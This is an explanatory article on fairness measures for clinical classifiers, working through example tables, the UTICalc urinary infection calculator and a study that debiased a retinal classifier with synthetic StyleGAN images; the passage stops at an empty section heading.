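# Fairness and accuracy in clinical classifiers, and how the choice of debiasing target changes the result

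## What does fairness between patient groups mean for a diagnostic classifier?

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that uses patient data, such as a chest X-ray, a retinal photograph or medical record entries, to estimate whether a patient has a given disease. Developers build one by fitting a statistical model to past cases with a known diagnosis. Many classifiers make more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others, depending on age, sex, race or skin tone. Research on fairness in medicine studies how to measure these differences, which of them matter, and how to reduce them. Attempts to reduce them are called debiasing, or bias mitigation.

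In *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022) describe cases where debiasing improved performance for every group and cases where it made performance worse for every group, but they call both rare. More often, the disadvantaged group gains and some other group loses. Readers need to know what a study measured before they can tell which of these happened.

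### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. A higher score means that disease is more likely. In an image classifier, a neural network computes the score from the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers until the scores fit the known diagnoses. A classifier that uses medical records can compute its score much more simply.

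UTICalc is a simple diagnostic calculator that doctors use to estimate the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes its first version, from 2018, which calculated the probability of infection from five yes-or-no facts: whether the child was under 12 months old, was a girl or an uncircumcised boy, was Black, had a fever above 39°C, and had no other source of fever. If the probability was 2% or more, the calculator recommended taking a urine sample by catheter, which is uncomfortable for a small child.

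That 2% is the decision threshold. If S is the score and t the threshold, the classifier flags the patient when S ≥ t. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. At 2%, UTICalc caught about 95% of infections, but it also flagged about 65% of the children who had none. Its designers accepted this because they judged a missed infection to be worse than an unneeded sample, so the threshold reflects a judgement about harm even before any groups are compared.

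### The measures, from one table

Suppose a classifier gives one of three possible scores to each of 1,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the disease is twice as common in group A.

| Score | A, with disease | A, without disease | B, with disease | B, without disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 760 | 40 | 760 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 100 | 900 |

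With a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags everybody in the lower two rows of scores.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags. It is 80% in group A (160 of 200) and 60% in group B (60 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the classifier flags. It is 5% in group A (40 of 800) and about 16% in group B (140 of 900). Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, so it is 95% in group A and about 84% in group B.

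Accuracy is the share of all patients, ill or healthy, whom the classifier labels correctly. It is 920 of 1,000 in group A and 820 of 1,000 in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can easily mislead. A rule that declared every patient in group B healthy would be right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the classifier, yet it would find nobody who was ill. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, warn that accuracy can mislead in this way when a disease is rare. They also point out that the two kinds of error do different harm, since a missed case can delay treatment, while a false alarm brings anxiety and needless tests.

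AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It compares every patient who has the disease with every patient in the same group who does not, and measures how often the ill patient has the higher score, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.88 in group A and 0.73 in group B, while random scoring would give 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though the scores would then be useless as estimates of risk.

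A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of disease, so that 90 in 100 patients with a score of 90% have the disease. In group A, all three scores are calibrated. In group B, the 5% score is calibrated, but only 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 90% are ill, and only 20 of the 100 with a score of 70% are.

### Six definitions of fairness

Each of the usual criteria compares one of these quantities across groups. In the formulas below, Y is the true disease status (1 for ill), Ŷ is the decision (1 for flagged), S is the score and G is the group. P(A ∣ B) is the probability of A among patients for whom B is true.

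| Criterion | Formula | What it would demand of a screening test | The classifier above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ G=b) | It flags the same share of each group. | Passes: 20% and 20% |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, G=b) | It catches the same share of the ill in each group. | Fails: 80% and 60% |
| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, G=b), for y = 0 and y = 1 | It catches the same share of the ill and falsely alarms the same share of the healthy. | Fails on both |
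| Equal accuracy | P(Ŷ=Y ∣ G=a) = P(Ŷ=Y ∣ G=b) | It gives the same share of correct results in each group. | Fails: 92% and 82% |
| Calibration within groups | P(Y=1 ∣ S=p, G=g) = p, for every p and g | A stated risk of 10% means 10 in 100 in every group. | Fails: a score of 90% means 90% in A and 40% in B |
| Best worst-group performance | h* = arg min over h of max over g of ε_g(h) | No available test has a lower error rate in the group that it serves worst. | Worst error rate is 18%, in B; no verdict without a rival classifier |

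*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity. Its main example was credit scoring, where equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. In a screening test, the loan corresponds to the follow-up care that a positive result brings. Anderson and colleagues chose equal opportunity to judge UTICalc because a screening tool is meant to identify people who are ill.

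Calibration within groups lets a doctor interpret a score the same way for patients in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, note that if the same score means different risks in two groups, whoever uses it has a reason to treat the groups differently. A doctor who had seen the table above would sensibly discount a 90% score for a patient from group B. Calibration and equalized odds usually conflict when the disease is more common in one group, so a developer can rarely satisfy every fairness criterion on the list.

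Best worst-group performance, also called minimax fairness, differs from the parity criteria because it does not require equality between groups. It selects the classifier whose largest group error is smallest, h* = arg min_h max_g ε_g(h), where ε_g(h) is the error of classifier h in group g. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula but in practice uses it as a relative standard, under which one classifier is fairer than another if it performs better for its worst-served group. Making the better-served group worse off can satisfy any of the parity criteria, but it does not make a classifier fairer by this standard.

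These six are a small sample. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness measures in 42 publications, only 19 of them designed for health care. They rate two of the most popular, the accuracy gap and equalized odds, as "inadvisable". The accuracy gap treats all errors alike and depends on one threshold, and equalized odds combines two error rates that are clearer when reported separately. They are more favorable to AUROC parity when a calibration measure accompanies it, and to net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false alarms. They would also rather require a minimum acceptable performance for all groups than seek parity whatever the consequences. Their criticism of the accuracy gap is fair, but readers cannot ignore the measure because much of the evidence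 on debiasing is reported that way.

The choice of metric can even reverse which group seems worse off. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding, so a "positive" result means a healthy patient. At a fixed threshold, the classifier had lower specificity for Black patients than for White patients, so it wrongly cleared a larger share of those who were ill. It also had higher sensitivity for Black patients, so it correctly cleared a larger share of those who were healthy. AUROC did not differ significantly between the two groups.

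### Why demographic parity suits diagnosis badly

The classifier in the table passes only the demographic parity test, and it is plainly worse for group B. A perfect classifier, which flags every ill person and nobody else, would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B, so it would fail that test. To pass, it would have to flag 100 healthy people in group B, miss 100 ill people in group A, or do some of each.

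Hardt and colleagues raised two general objections to demographic parity. It allows careful decisions in one group and careless ones in the other, and it rules out the perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group. Ricci Lara and colleagues give a medical example with two groups of 20 patients, where 8 are ill in one group and 4 in the other. A classifier that makes no mistakes violates demographic parity but satisfies equal opportunity.

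Diseases are often more common in one group than in another. Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020), in *TARA*, mention age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease of older people, and it would be strange to want a test for it to flag young people just as often. In the Boston X-ray collection that Zhang and colleagues used, 4.0% of images from White patients are labelled as showing a collapsed lung, compared with 1.8% of images from Black patients. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* uses the difference in flagging rates between groups, normally a measure of unfairness, to check whether a model reproduces differences in prevalence that earlier research had established.

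Everything above assumes that the recorded diagnoses are right, but they may not be. If one group has had less access to care, its records will show less disease than it really has, and a classifier that reproduces the records perfectly will reproduce that underdiagnosis. Matos and colleagues therefore see a role for measures that ignore the labels, such as demographic parity, when the labels themselves may be unfair. When a radiologist in Zhang's team checked 1,200 reports that an automatic labeller had marked as showing no finding, the label was right only 64.1% of the time, and it was least reliable for patients over 80. Demographic parity can help flag such problems, but it is a poor target to optimise because it doesn't distinguish a real difference in disease from a difference in record-keeping.

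### Overall accuracy depends on who is in the test set

Studies of debiasing often report overall accuracy, the share of all test cases that the classifier gets right. This number can move while the classifier stays exactly the same. With accuracies of 92% in group A and 82% in group B:

| Test set | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% group A, 10% group B | 91% |
| 50% group A, 50% group B | 87% |
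| 10% group A, 90% group B | 83% |

The mix of ill and healthy patients matters too, and it changes the accuracy of each group. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, set out the relation:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

One example is the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart test with a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. It is right for about 89% of patients when 5% of them have coronary disease, 76% when half do, and 63% when 90% do.

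Accuracy gaps also depend on prevalence. If half of the test patients in each group had the disease, the classifier in the first table would have an accuracy of 87.5% in group A and about 72% in group B, and the gap would grow from 10 points to about 15. Even equalized odds does not guarantee equal accuracy. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in both groups, and the prevalences stayed at 20% and 10%, its accuracies would be 92% and 93.5%. Paul and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their test sets across disease status and group, but their overall accuracy therefore applies to a mix of patients that no clinic has.

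### Three meanings of "debiasing target"

People trying to make a classifier fairer use the word "target" for three quite different aims.

Fairness between patient groups can mean whichever measure of it the developer tries to improve. For chest X-rays, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* focuses on underdiagnosis, because a patient whom the software wrongly clears may wait longer for treatment. A developer with this target would try to equalise the share of ill patients the classifier misses across patient groups, and might tolerate unequal rates of false alarms.

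"Debiasing target" can also mean the feature of the data that the developer alters or hides. In 2022 the makers of UTICalc removed race from its inputs. Group membership can't be removed from an image this way, because the signs of it are spread across the picture. Paul and colleagues tried two other methods on retinal photographs. One was to generate synthetic images of patients missing from the training data, either by changing apparent skin tone or by adding signs of disease. The other was to train a second network to predict the patient's group from the classifier's internal representation, and to penalise the classifier whenever the prediction was correct. Ricci Lara and colleagues cite a retinal study in which adding synthetic images to the training data narrowed the gap in diagnostic accuracy between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients.

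Finally, fairness can concern which outcome the classifier predicts. Matos and colleagues recount the best-known case, in which a model meant to identify Americans with high health needs predicted their health-care costs instead. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less, and the model underestimated how ill they were. The remedy in that case is to predict a different outcome.

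### Does fairness cost accuracy?

The question has no answer as it stands. Suppose a developer retrains the classifier from the first table. In group A, the new version correctly identifies 160 of the 200 ill patients and 730 of the 800 healthy ones, an accuracy of 89%. In group B, it correctly identifies 40 of the 100 ill patients and 830 of the 900 healthy ones, an accuracy of 87%. The accuracy gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2.

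Whether trying to make the classifier fairer appears to reduce its accuracy depends on the mix of patients in the test set. Replacing the old classifier with the new one raises overall accuracy from 87% to 88% on a test set with equal numbers from each group, but lowers it from 91% to 88.8% on one that is 90% group A. It is also unclear whether the new classifier is fairer. The gap in sensitivity between the groups doubled from 20 points to 40, because the new classifier gained accuracy in group B mainly by flagging fewer people there, including people who were ill.

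UTICalc's results with real patients also depend on the measure. Anderson and colleagues found that the 2022 version came significantly closer to equal opportunity between Black and non-Black children than the 2018 version. They also estimated the value of the resulting decisions, counting catheters, antibiotics and missed infections against it. This value was practically unchanged, at 0.9504 for the 2018 version and 0.9499 for the 2022 version, where higher is better. The difference in value between the two groups did not change significantly either.

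The choice of baseline, the classifier that the debiased one is compared with, also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared their debiasing methods with a classifier whose training data repeated images from the smaller groups until all groups were equally large. This baseline is harder to beat than a classifier with no adjustment, so a method that beats the unadjusted classifier may offer no improvement over the balanced one. The 2022 version of UTICalc dropped race but also added two inputs, the duration of the fever and any history of urinary infection, so comparing it with the 2018 version cannot isolate the effect of race. A 2020 analysis found that removing race alone narrowed the gap in sensitivity and had a negligible effect on the total number of infections found.

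## What happened when a retinal classifier was debiased in two ways?

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, so clinics regularly photograph the retinas of patients with diabetes. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Diagnostics*, Burlina, Joshi and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to read such photographs. They deliberately excluded people with darker skin who had DR from the training data, then filled the gap with synthetic images.

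The researchers made those images in two ways. In one, they changed images of diseased retinas to resemble the retinas of darker-skinned patients. In the other, they added signs of disease to images that already had that appearance. The debiasing target is the feature they altered, which was appearance in the first method and disease in the second. Both methods produce the same kind of image, but the resulting classifiers performed differently on the test set.

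### The photographs and the missing patients

The photographs came from EyePACS, a telemedicine programme that screens people for retinopathy. Its public collection holds 88,692 images from 44,346 people, one for each eye. Each image has a grade from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most severe). Burlina and colleagues counted grades 0 and 1 as "healthy", although grade 1 means mild disease, and grades 2 to 4 as "referable", meaning the patient should be sent for further care.

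The public collection did not include ethnicity. Katia Pacheco, a clinician and co-author, looked at 1,555 of the images and sorted them into lighter skin, darker skin and indeterminate, using three signs:

- **Pigmentation.** Melanin in the layer behind the retina darkens the photograph, and people with more melanin in their skin tend to have more of it there.
- **Blood vessels.** People of African descent have wider small arteries in the retina on average.
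- **Optic disc.** This is the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The hollow at its centre, the cup, takes up more of the disc on average in people of African descent.

The team discarded the indeterminate images and trained a second classifier on the others to label the remaining tens of thousands of photographs. This classifier agreed with the clinician on 89% of validation images.

The team then built these training and test sets. The training counts include images they held back for validation.

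| | Lighter skin, healthy | Lighter skin, diseased | Darker skin, healthy | Darker skin, diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline training | 5,330 | 10,660 | 5,330 | 0 |
| Debiased training | 10,660 (each image twice) | 10,660 | 10,660 (each image twice) | 10,660 (synthetic) |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the baseline training set, every darker-skin retina is healthy and two thirds of the lighter-skin retinas are diseased, even though half of the images overall show disease. A classifier can reduce its training error by treating dark pigmentation as a sign of health. The baseline classifier's errors are consistent with this shortcut. It missed disease in 65 of the 100 diseased darker-skin retinas in the test set and raised false alarms on 39 of the 100 healthy lighter-skin ones.

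The team tested all three classifiers, the baseline and the two debiased models, on the same 400 images. The test set is small because it includes only real photographs that the clinician had labelled by hand.

### How the generator changes one feature of a retina

The synthetic images came from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. This type of network trains two parts against each other, a generator that makes images and a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. StyleGAN starts from 512 random numbers and converts them into another list of 512 numbers, w. Sixteen copies of w control the picture at different scales, from coarse structure to fine detail. The latent space is the space of all possible values of w. Each point in it corresponds to an image, so changing w changes the image.

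Moving w in an arbitrary direction changes many things at once. The pigmentation might darken while the vessels shift and the signs of disease fade. Burlina and colleagues needed a path that changed one feature and left the others alone. For the first method, they found it in six steps:

1. They trained StyleGAN on the same images as the baseline classifier, so it never saw a real diseased retina from the darker-skin group.
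2. They generated about 120,000 synthetic retinas and kept the w that belonged to each.
3. They trained an image classifier to tell darker-skin from lighter-skin retinas, using equal numbers of each.
4. They took the synthetic retinas that the baseline classed as healthy, labelled them with this appearance classifier, and trained another classifier to predict the label from w alone.
5. They took 10,660 synthetic retinas that the baseline classed as diseased, and moved the w of each in small steps towards a darker-skin appearance.
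6. They turned each new w back into an image and added it to the training data as a diseased darker-skin retina.

The classifier from step 4 guides the movement in step 5. Let y(w) be the probability it gives that w belongs to a darker-skin retina. The update is

w_{k+1} = w_k − η ∇_w J(y(w_k), 1)

where k counts the steps, η sets their size, and J is the squared difference between the current probability and the desired value of 1. Writing J as (y(w) − 1)² and taking its gradient gives

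w_{k+1} = w_k + 2η (1 − y(w_k)) ∇_w y(w_k)

The last term, ∇_w y, points in the direction that raises the probability fastest. The factor 1 − y is 0.8 when the probability is 20% and 0.1 when it is 90%, so if the gradient's length stays the same, the steps shrink as the image approaches the desired appearance. Paul and colleagues, who reused the method, explain that this optimisation is easier with a classifier that works directly on w than with one that works on pixels.

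The restriction to healthy retinas in step 4 probably matters, because pigmentation varied only among healthy retinas in the training data. A classifier also trained on diseased retinas might have partly associated darker pigmentation with the absence of disease. Steps in its direction would then have erased the disease they were meant to preserve.

However, the formula doesn't hold the disease fixed, so the disease is preserved only if the path happens not to change it. Burlina and colleagues show three pairs of images in which the disease looks unchanged. They also noticed that the generator had mostly darkened the pigmentation and had changed the vessels and the optic disc less, although the clinician had used all three signs.

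Step 5 has another weakness. The baseline decided which synthetic retinas counted as diseased, and it had wrongly flagged 39% of the healthy retinas from lighter-skinned people in the test set. Some of the 10,660 starting images may therefore have had no referable disease.

### Two routes to the same missing patients

The second method works the same way but alters the signs of disease, starting from synthetic retinas that already have a darker-skin appearance.

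| | Appearance-optimised model | DR-status-optimised model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | A synthetic retina with referable disease | A synthetic retina with a darker-skin appearance |
| Feature altered | Appearance, towards darker skin | Disease status, towards referable disease |
| Meant to stay the same | Disease and vessels | Pigmentation and vessels |
| Image added to training | A diseased retina with a darker-skin appearance | A diseased retina with a darker-skin appearance |

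The study's names for the two models are a little misleading. Both models learn to detect retinopathy, and neither optimises a fairness measure. "Optimised" refers only to the feature that the gradient steps changed in the synthetic images. The researchers chose equal accuracy as their criterion of fairness and measured the accuracy gap after training.

### Accuracy and parity on the test set

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Overall | Accuracy gap |
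|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.0% | 60.5% | 66.75% | 12.5 points |
| Appearance-optimised | 78.5% | 71.0% | 74.75% | 7.5 points |
| DR-status-optimised | 72.0% | 71.5% | 71.75% | 0.5 points |

Because the test set has 200 images from each group, overall accuracy is the average of the two group accuracies. For the appearance-optimised model, this is (78.5 + 71.0) / 2 = 74.75%, or 299 correct answers out of 400, compared with 287 for the DR-status-optimised model and 267 for the baseline. All three accuracies are lower than those in some other EyePACS studies, partly because Burlina and colleagues kept poor-quality images and tested on equal numbers of diseased and healthy retinas.

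Both debiased models have higher overall accuracy and a smaller gap than the baseline, so a developer who replaced the baseline with either one would not have to trade accuracy for parity, at least on this test set. Choosing between the two debiased models does involve a trade-off. The DR-status-optimised model's gap is 7 points smaller than the other's, but its overall accuracy is 3 points lower.

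That choice raises accuracy for darker-skinned patients by only half a point, or one image out of 200, and lowers it for lighter-skinned patients by 6.5 points, or 13 images. Nearly all of the extra parity therefore comes from worse results for the better-served group, which is close to levelling down. By contrast, the DR-status-optimised model is 11 points more accurate than the baseline for darker-skinned patients and only one point less accurate for lighter-skinned patients.

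The models rank in the same order when compared by AUROC. The gap in AUROC between the groups was 0.18 for the baseline, 0.08 for the appearance-optimised model and 0.05 for the DR-status-optimised model. Burlina and colleagues consider AUROC more reliable than accuracy. They later proposed weighted scores that combine accuracy with the gap between groups.

### Missed disease and false alarms

The published sensitivities and specificities make it possible to separate missed disease from false alarms. With 100 images of each kind in the test set, the percentages are also counts:

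| | Missed disease, lighter skin | Missed disease, darker skin | False alarms, lighter skin | False alarms, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 65 | 39 | 14 |
| Appearance-optimised | 26 | 44 | 17 | 14 |
| DR-status-optimised | 22 | 42 | 34 | 15 |

For darker-skinned patients, both debiased models improved on the baseline almost entirely by detecting more disease. Sensitivity rose from 35% to 56% with the appearance-optimised model and to 58% with the DR-status-optimised model, while false alarms hardly changed. This is a real benefit in a screening test, though both models still missed more than 40% of the diseased retinas in this group.

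This table makes the DR-status-optimised model's near-perfect parity in accuracy look much less impressive. The model made 56 errors on lighter-skin retinas and 57 on darker-skin ones, but lighter-skinned patients got more false alarms, while darker-skinned patients had their disease missed almost twice as often. These differences nearly cancel out in overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of error together.

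Equalized odds reverses the ranking of the two models. Their sensitivity gaps are too close to matter, at 18 points for the appearance-optimised model and 20 for the DR-status-optimised one, but their gaps in false positive rate are 3 and 19 points. Burlina and colleagues write that their debiased models achieved parity for specificity. This is a fair description of the appearance-optimised model, with specificities of 83% and 86%, but not of the DR-status-optimised model, with 66% and 85%.

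Among lighter-skinned patients, the appearance-optimised model raised 22 fewer false alarms than the baseline but missed 11 more cases of disease. The baseline was the safest model for those who had referable retinopathy. Whether lighter-skinned patients as a group are better off with the appearance-optimised model depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unneeded referral.

The equal numbers of ill and healthy retinas also matter, because most people who attend screening do not have referable disease. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) used EyePACS data with recorded ethnicity, in which about 10% of images from Caucasian patients and 15% of images from patients of African descent have grade 2 or worse. Applying those shares to the two skin groups gives very different accuracies. For lighter-skinned patients, the accuracy of the DR-status-optimised model becomes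 0.10 × 78% + 0.90 × 66% = 67.2%.

| | Lighter skin, 10% diseased | Darker skin, 15% diseased | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.4% | 78.4% | 15.0 points, darker skin ahead |
| Appearance-optimised | 82.1% | 81.5% | 0.6 points, lighter skin ahead |
| DR-status-optimised | 67.2% | 81.0% | 13.8 points, darker skin ahead |

Now the appearance-optimised model has both the higher accuracy and the smaller gap, so there is no longer a trade-off between the two models. The baseline even appears to favour darker-skinned patients because it rarely gives false positives among the many who are healthy, although it misses 65% of those who are ill. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same in a screening population, and the study's skin groups are not the same as these ethnic groups. In practice, a developer would probably also choose a different decision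 threshold. Still, few clinics would see the 0.5-point gap, because it comes from a test set in which half of the patients are ill.

### Can 400 images separate the two models?

Only partly. With 200 images per group, each group's accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points on either side. For lighter-skinned patients, where the models differ most, the interval runs from 72.8% to 84.2% for the appearance-optimised model and from 65.8% to 78.2% for the DR-status-optimised one. The intervals for the accuracy gap overlap even more:

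| | Accuracy gap | 95% confidence interval | P-value for no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.5 points | 3.4 to 21.7 | 0.008 |
| Appearance-optimised | 7.5 points | −1.0 to 16.0 | 0.085 |
| DR-status-optimised | 0.5 points | −8.3 to 9.3 | 0.912 |

The P-values are for tests of whether each model treats the groups equally, and only the baseline clearly fails. Burlina and colleagues did not test whether one debiased model has a smaller gap than the other. A high P-value also doesn't prove parity. The DR-status-optimised model's interval includes both a gap of 9 points in favour of lighter-skinned patients and a gap of 8 points in favour of darker-skinned patients.

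The published intervals allow a rough comparison if one treats the models' errors as independent. The 7-point difference between their gaps then has an interval of about −5 to 19, and the 3-point difference in overall accuracy has an interval of about −3 to 9. Both intervals include zero. Since the two models classified the same images, a paired test, which uses the images that only one of them classified correctly, would probably be more precise, but the article does not include the per-image results it requires.

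The evidence that debiasing helped at all is stronger. By the same rough method, the appearance-optimised model's gain of 8 points in overall accuracy over the baseline has an interval of about 2 to 14. The DR-status-optimised model's gain of 5 points is less certain, with an interval of about −1 to 11, but the increase in sensitivity for darker-skinned patients in both models is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. All these intervals reflect only the limited number of test images, and not how much the results would shift if the same network were trained again from a different random start.

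Burlina and colleagues also tested the models on a much larger set of 6,291 real images of diseased darker-skin retinas that they had kept out of training. Sensitivity was 38.5% for the baseline, 52.6% (interval 51.4% to 53.9%) for the appearance-optimised model and 49.8% (48.5% to 51.0%) for the DR-status-optimised model. The intervals for the two debiased models do not overlap, and the difference amounts to about 180 images. The appearance-optimised model's lead on this set is stronger evidence than the DR-status-optimised model's lead in sensitivity on the small test set, which was two images out of 100.

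This set contains no healthy retinas and none from patients with lighter skin, so it cannot be used to measure an accuracy gap. Its skin labels also come from the second classifier, not the clinician, and some will be wrong.

The comparison of the two models also seems to be a late addition to the study. Burlina, Joshi and colleagues (2020) reported a single debiased model in the May 2020 abstract of their preprint, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Disease Diagnostics*, with an accuracy of 77.5% for one group and 70.0% for the other. They then called the groups "whites" and "blacks". The preprint's final version, from December 2020, includes both models and refers to lighter and darker skin instead. Its results match those in the journal article, apart from a misprint in one table cell. A comparison added during revision can be sound, but this one is better treated as exploratory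 than as a test of a prediction.

### An artificial gap and a rough label

The accuracy gap in this study came from how the researchers built the training data. They acknowledge this and stress that EyePACS itself is ethnically diverse. Djoumessi and Berens trained the same type of network on EyePACS images without removing any group. Their classifier performed better for patients of African descent than for Caucasian patients, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.83 and a sensitivity of 64% compared with 54%. Specificity was 97% for both. Their task was somewhat different, since they counted any retinopathy from grade 1 upwards as disease, but their results show nothing like the 2021 baseline's failure on darker-skin retinas.

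The natural data still has differences. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), a classifier that assigned one of five grades to EyePACS images was between 81% and 90% accurate, depending on the patient's ethnicity.

Real collections also tend to have a few patients from a neglected group rather than none, which Burlina and colleagues acknowledge would be a different problem. A hundred real images of diseased darker-skin retinas might make the choice between the two methods unimportant, or might favour one of them, and we can't tell which from their experiment. They also warn that some diseases look different in different populations. StyleGAN learned what retinopathy looks like only from lighter-skin retinas, so it could not reproduce a form of the disease that occurs mainly in people with darker skin.

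After the experiments, someone who had helped design the dataset told the team that about 5.4% of its images came from African American patients, and about 1.3% from African American patients with referable disease. That would be roughly 4,800 and 1,150 images. Yet the study labeled more than 11,800 images as "darker-skin", including almost 6,400 with referable disease. Most of that group must therefore have been patients of other backgrounds, or lighter-skinned patients with the wrong label. The results apply to retinas that look a certain way, and it would be a mistake to read them as results for Black patients.

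Pigmentation is a poor guide to ethnicity. Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, measured retinal pigmentation in 44,320 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Pigmentation was strongly associated with ethnicity, but the ethnic groups overlapped widely. When the researchers divided the images into five bands by pigmentation, every ethnic group appeared in every band, except that the lightest had no Chinese participants. The scores for a person's two eyes did not always match either, with a correlation of 0.79. Burlina and colleagues note that the flash, the size of the pupil and the length of the eye can all make a single photograph misleading.

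How the groups are defined can change the size of the accuracy gap considerably. In the follow-up by Paul and colleagues, a baseline classifier had a gap of 10.5 points on 400 images grouped by the clinician's labels, but only 3.5 points on 2,400 other images grouped by computer-measured pigmentation.

### Why did lighter-skinned patients gain?

Surprisingly, adding images of darker-skin retinas improved accuracy for lighter-skinned patients, from 73.0% to 78.5%, but only when the researchers had altered appearance. Burlina and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images gave the classifier more diverse features to learn from, which might also have helped it with lighter-skin retinas. They did not test this explanation, and it does not account for why the DR-status-optimised model, which received just as many synthetic images, did not improve for lighter-skinned patients.

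Another possible cause is that the team used every healthy real image twice to balance the training data. This reduced the share of diseased images among lighter-skin retinas from two thirds to one half, which should make a classifier less likely to predict disease in them. Both debiased models did produce fewer false alarms and miss more disease in lighter-skinned patients. But both used the same duplicates, and false alarms fell by 22 points in one and only 5 in the other, so duplication alone can't explain the difference. A control model trained with the duplicates and no synthetic images would have shown how much the duplication contributed.

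The remaining difference is where the disease in the synthetic images came from. In the appearance-optimised model's training set, the disease was already in the starting image, and StyleGAN had learned to generate it from thousands of real diseased retinas. In the other training set, the gradient steps added it to a retina that may have had none. Disease added this way could be less varied or less realistic, so the classifier would learn less about real disease from it. This is speculation too, but clinicians could test it by grading both sets of synthetic images without knowing which was which.

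Adding disease can also improve accuracy for the better-served group. In *AI Fairness via Domain Adaptation*, Joshi and Burlina (2021) used this method alone for age-related macular degeneration, with patients who had reported their own race. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.7% for Caucasian patients and from 63.0% to 79.9% for African American patients.

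## Why can equal performance cost accuracy?

The retinal baseline could improve a lot for darker-skinned patients because its training data contained none of their diseased retinas. A conflict between parity and accuracy is easier to see in a classifier that already makes the best possible use of correct data. Such a classifier can still miss more disease in one group than in another, and reducing that difference means replacing some good decisions with worse ones.

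### An example with two scores

Suppose a classifier gives each patient a score of either 0.1 or 0.6 and flags those who score 0.5 or more. The scores are calibrated, so in both groups 10 in 100 patients with the lower score have the disease, and 60 in 100 with the higher score. The groups differ only in how many patients get each score: 20% of group A score 0.6, compared with 50% of group B. With 1,000 patients in each group, the numbers are:

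| Score | A, with disease | A, without disease | B, with disease | B, without disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (flagged) | 120 | 80 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.1 (not flagged) | 80 | 720 | 50 | 450 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 350 | 650 |

The classifier applies one rule to everybody, but it performs differently in the two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 120 / 200 = 60% | 300 / 350 = 86% |
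| False positive rate | 80 / 800 = 10% | 200 / 650 = 31% |
| Accuracy | 840 / 1,000 = 84% | 750 / 1,000 = 75% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 120 / 200 = 60% | 300 / 500 = 60% |

It isn't obvious which group is worse off. The classifier is less accurate and raises more false alarms for group B, but it misses 40% of the ill patients in group A and only 14% of those in group B.

Suppose a hospital wants equal sensitivity and has only these scores to work with. It could lower sensitivity in group B by flagging only 70% of the high scorers there, chosen at random because they all have the same score. That catches 210 of the 350 ill patients, or 60%, the same as in group A. It also produces 60 fewer false alarms but 90 more missed cases, so accuracy in group B falls from 75% to 72%.

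The hospital could instead raise sensitivity in group A by flagging all the high scorers and a random 64% of the low scorers. That catches about 51 more ill patients, which brings sensitivity to 86%, but it flags about 463 more healthy people. Accuracy in group A falls from 84% to 43%.

The first option is pure levelling down, since it helps nobody in group A. It widens the accuracy gap from 9 points to 12. Both options decide at random who gets follow-up care. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) consider randomised corrections of this kind ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks.

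### Where the cost comes from

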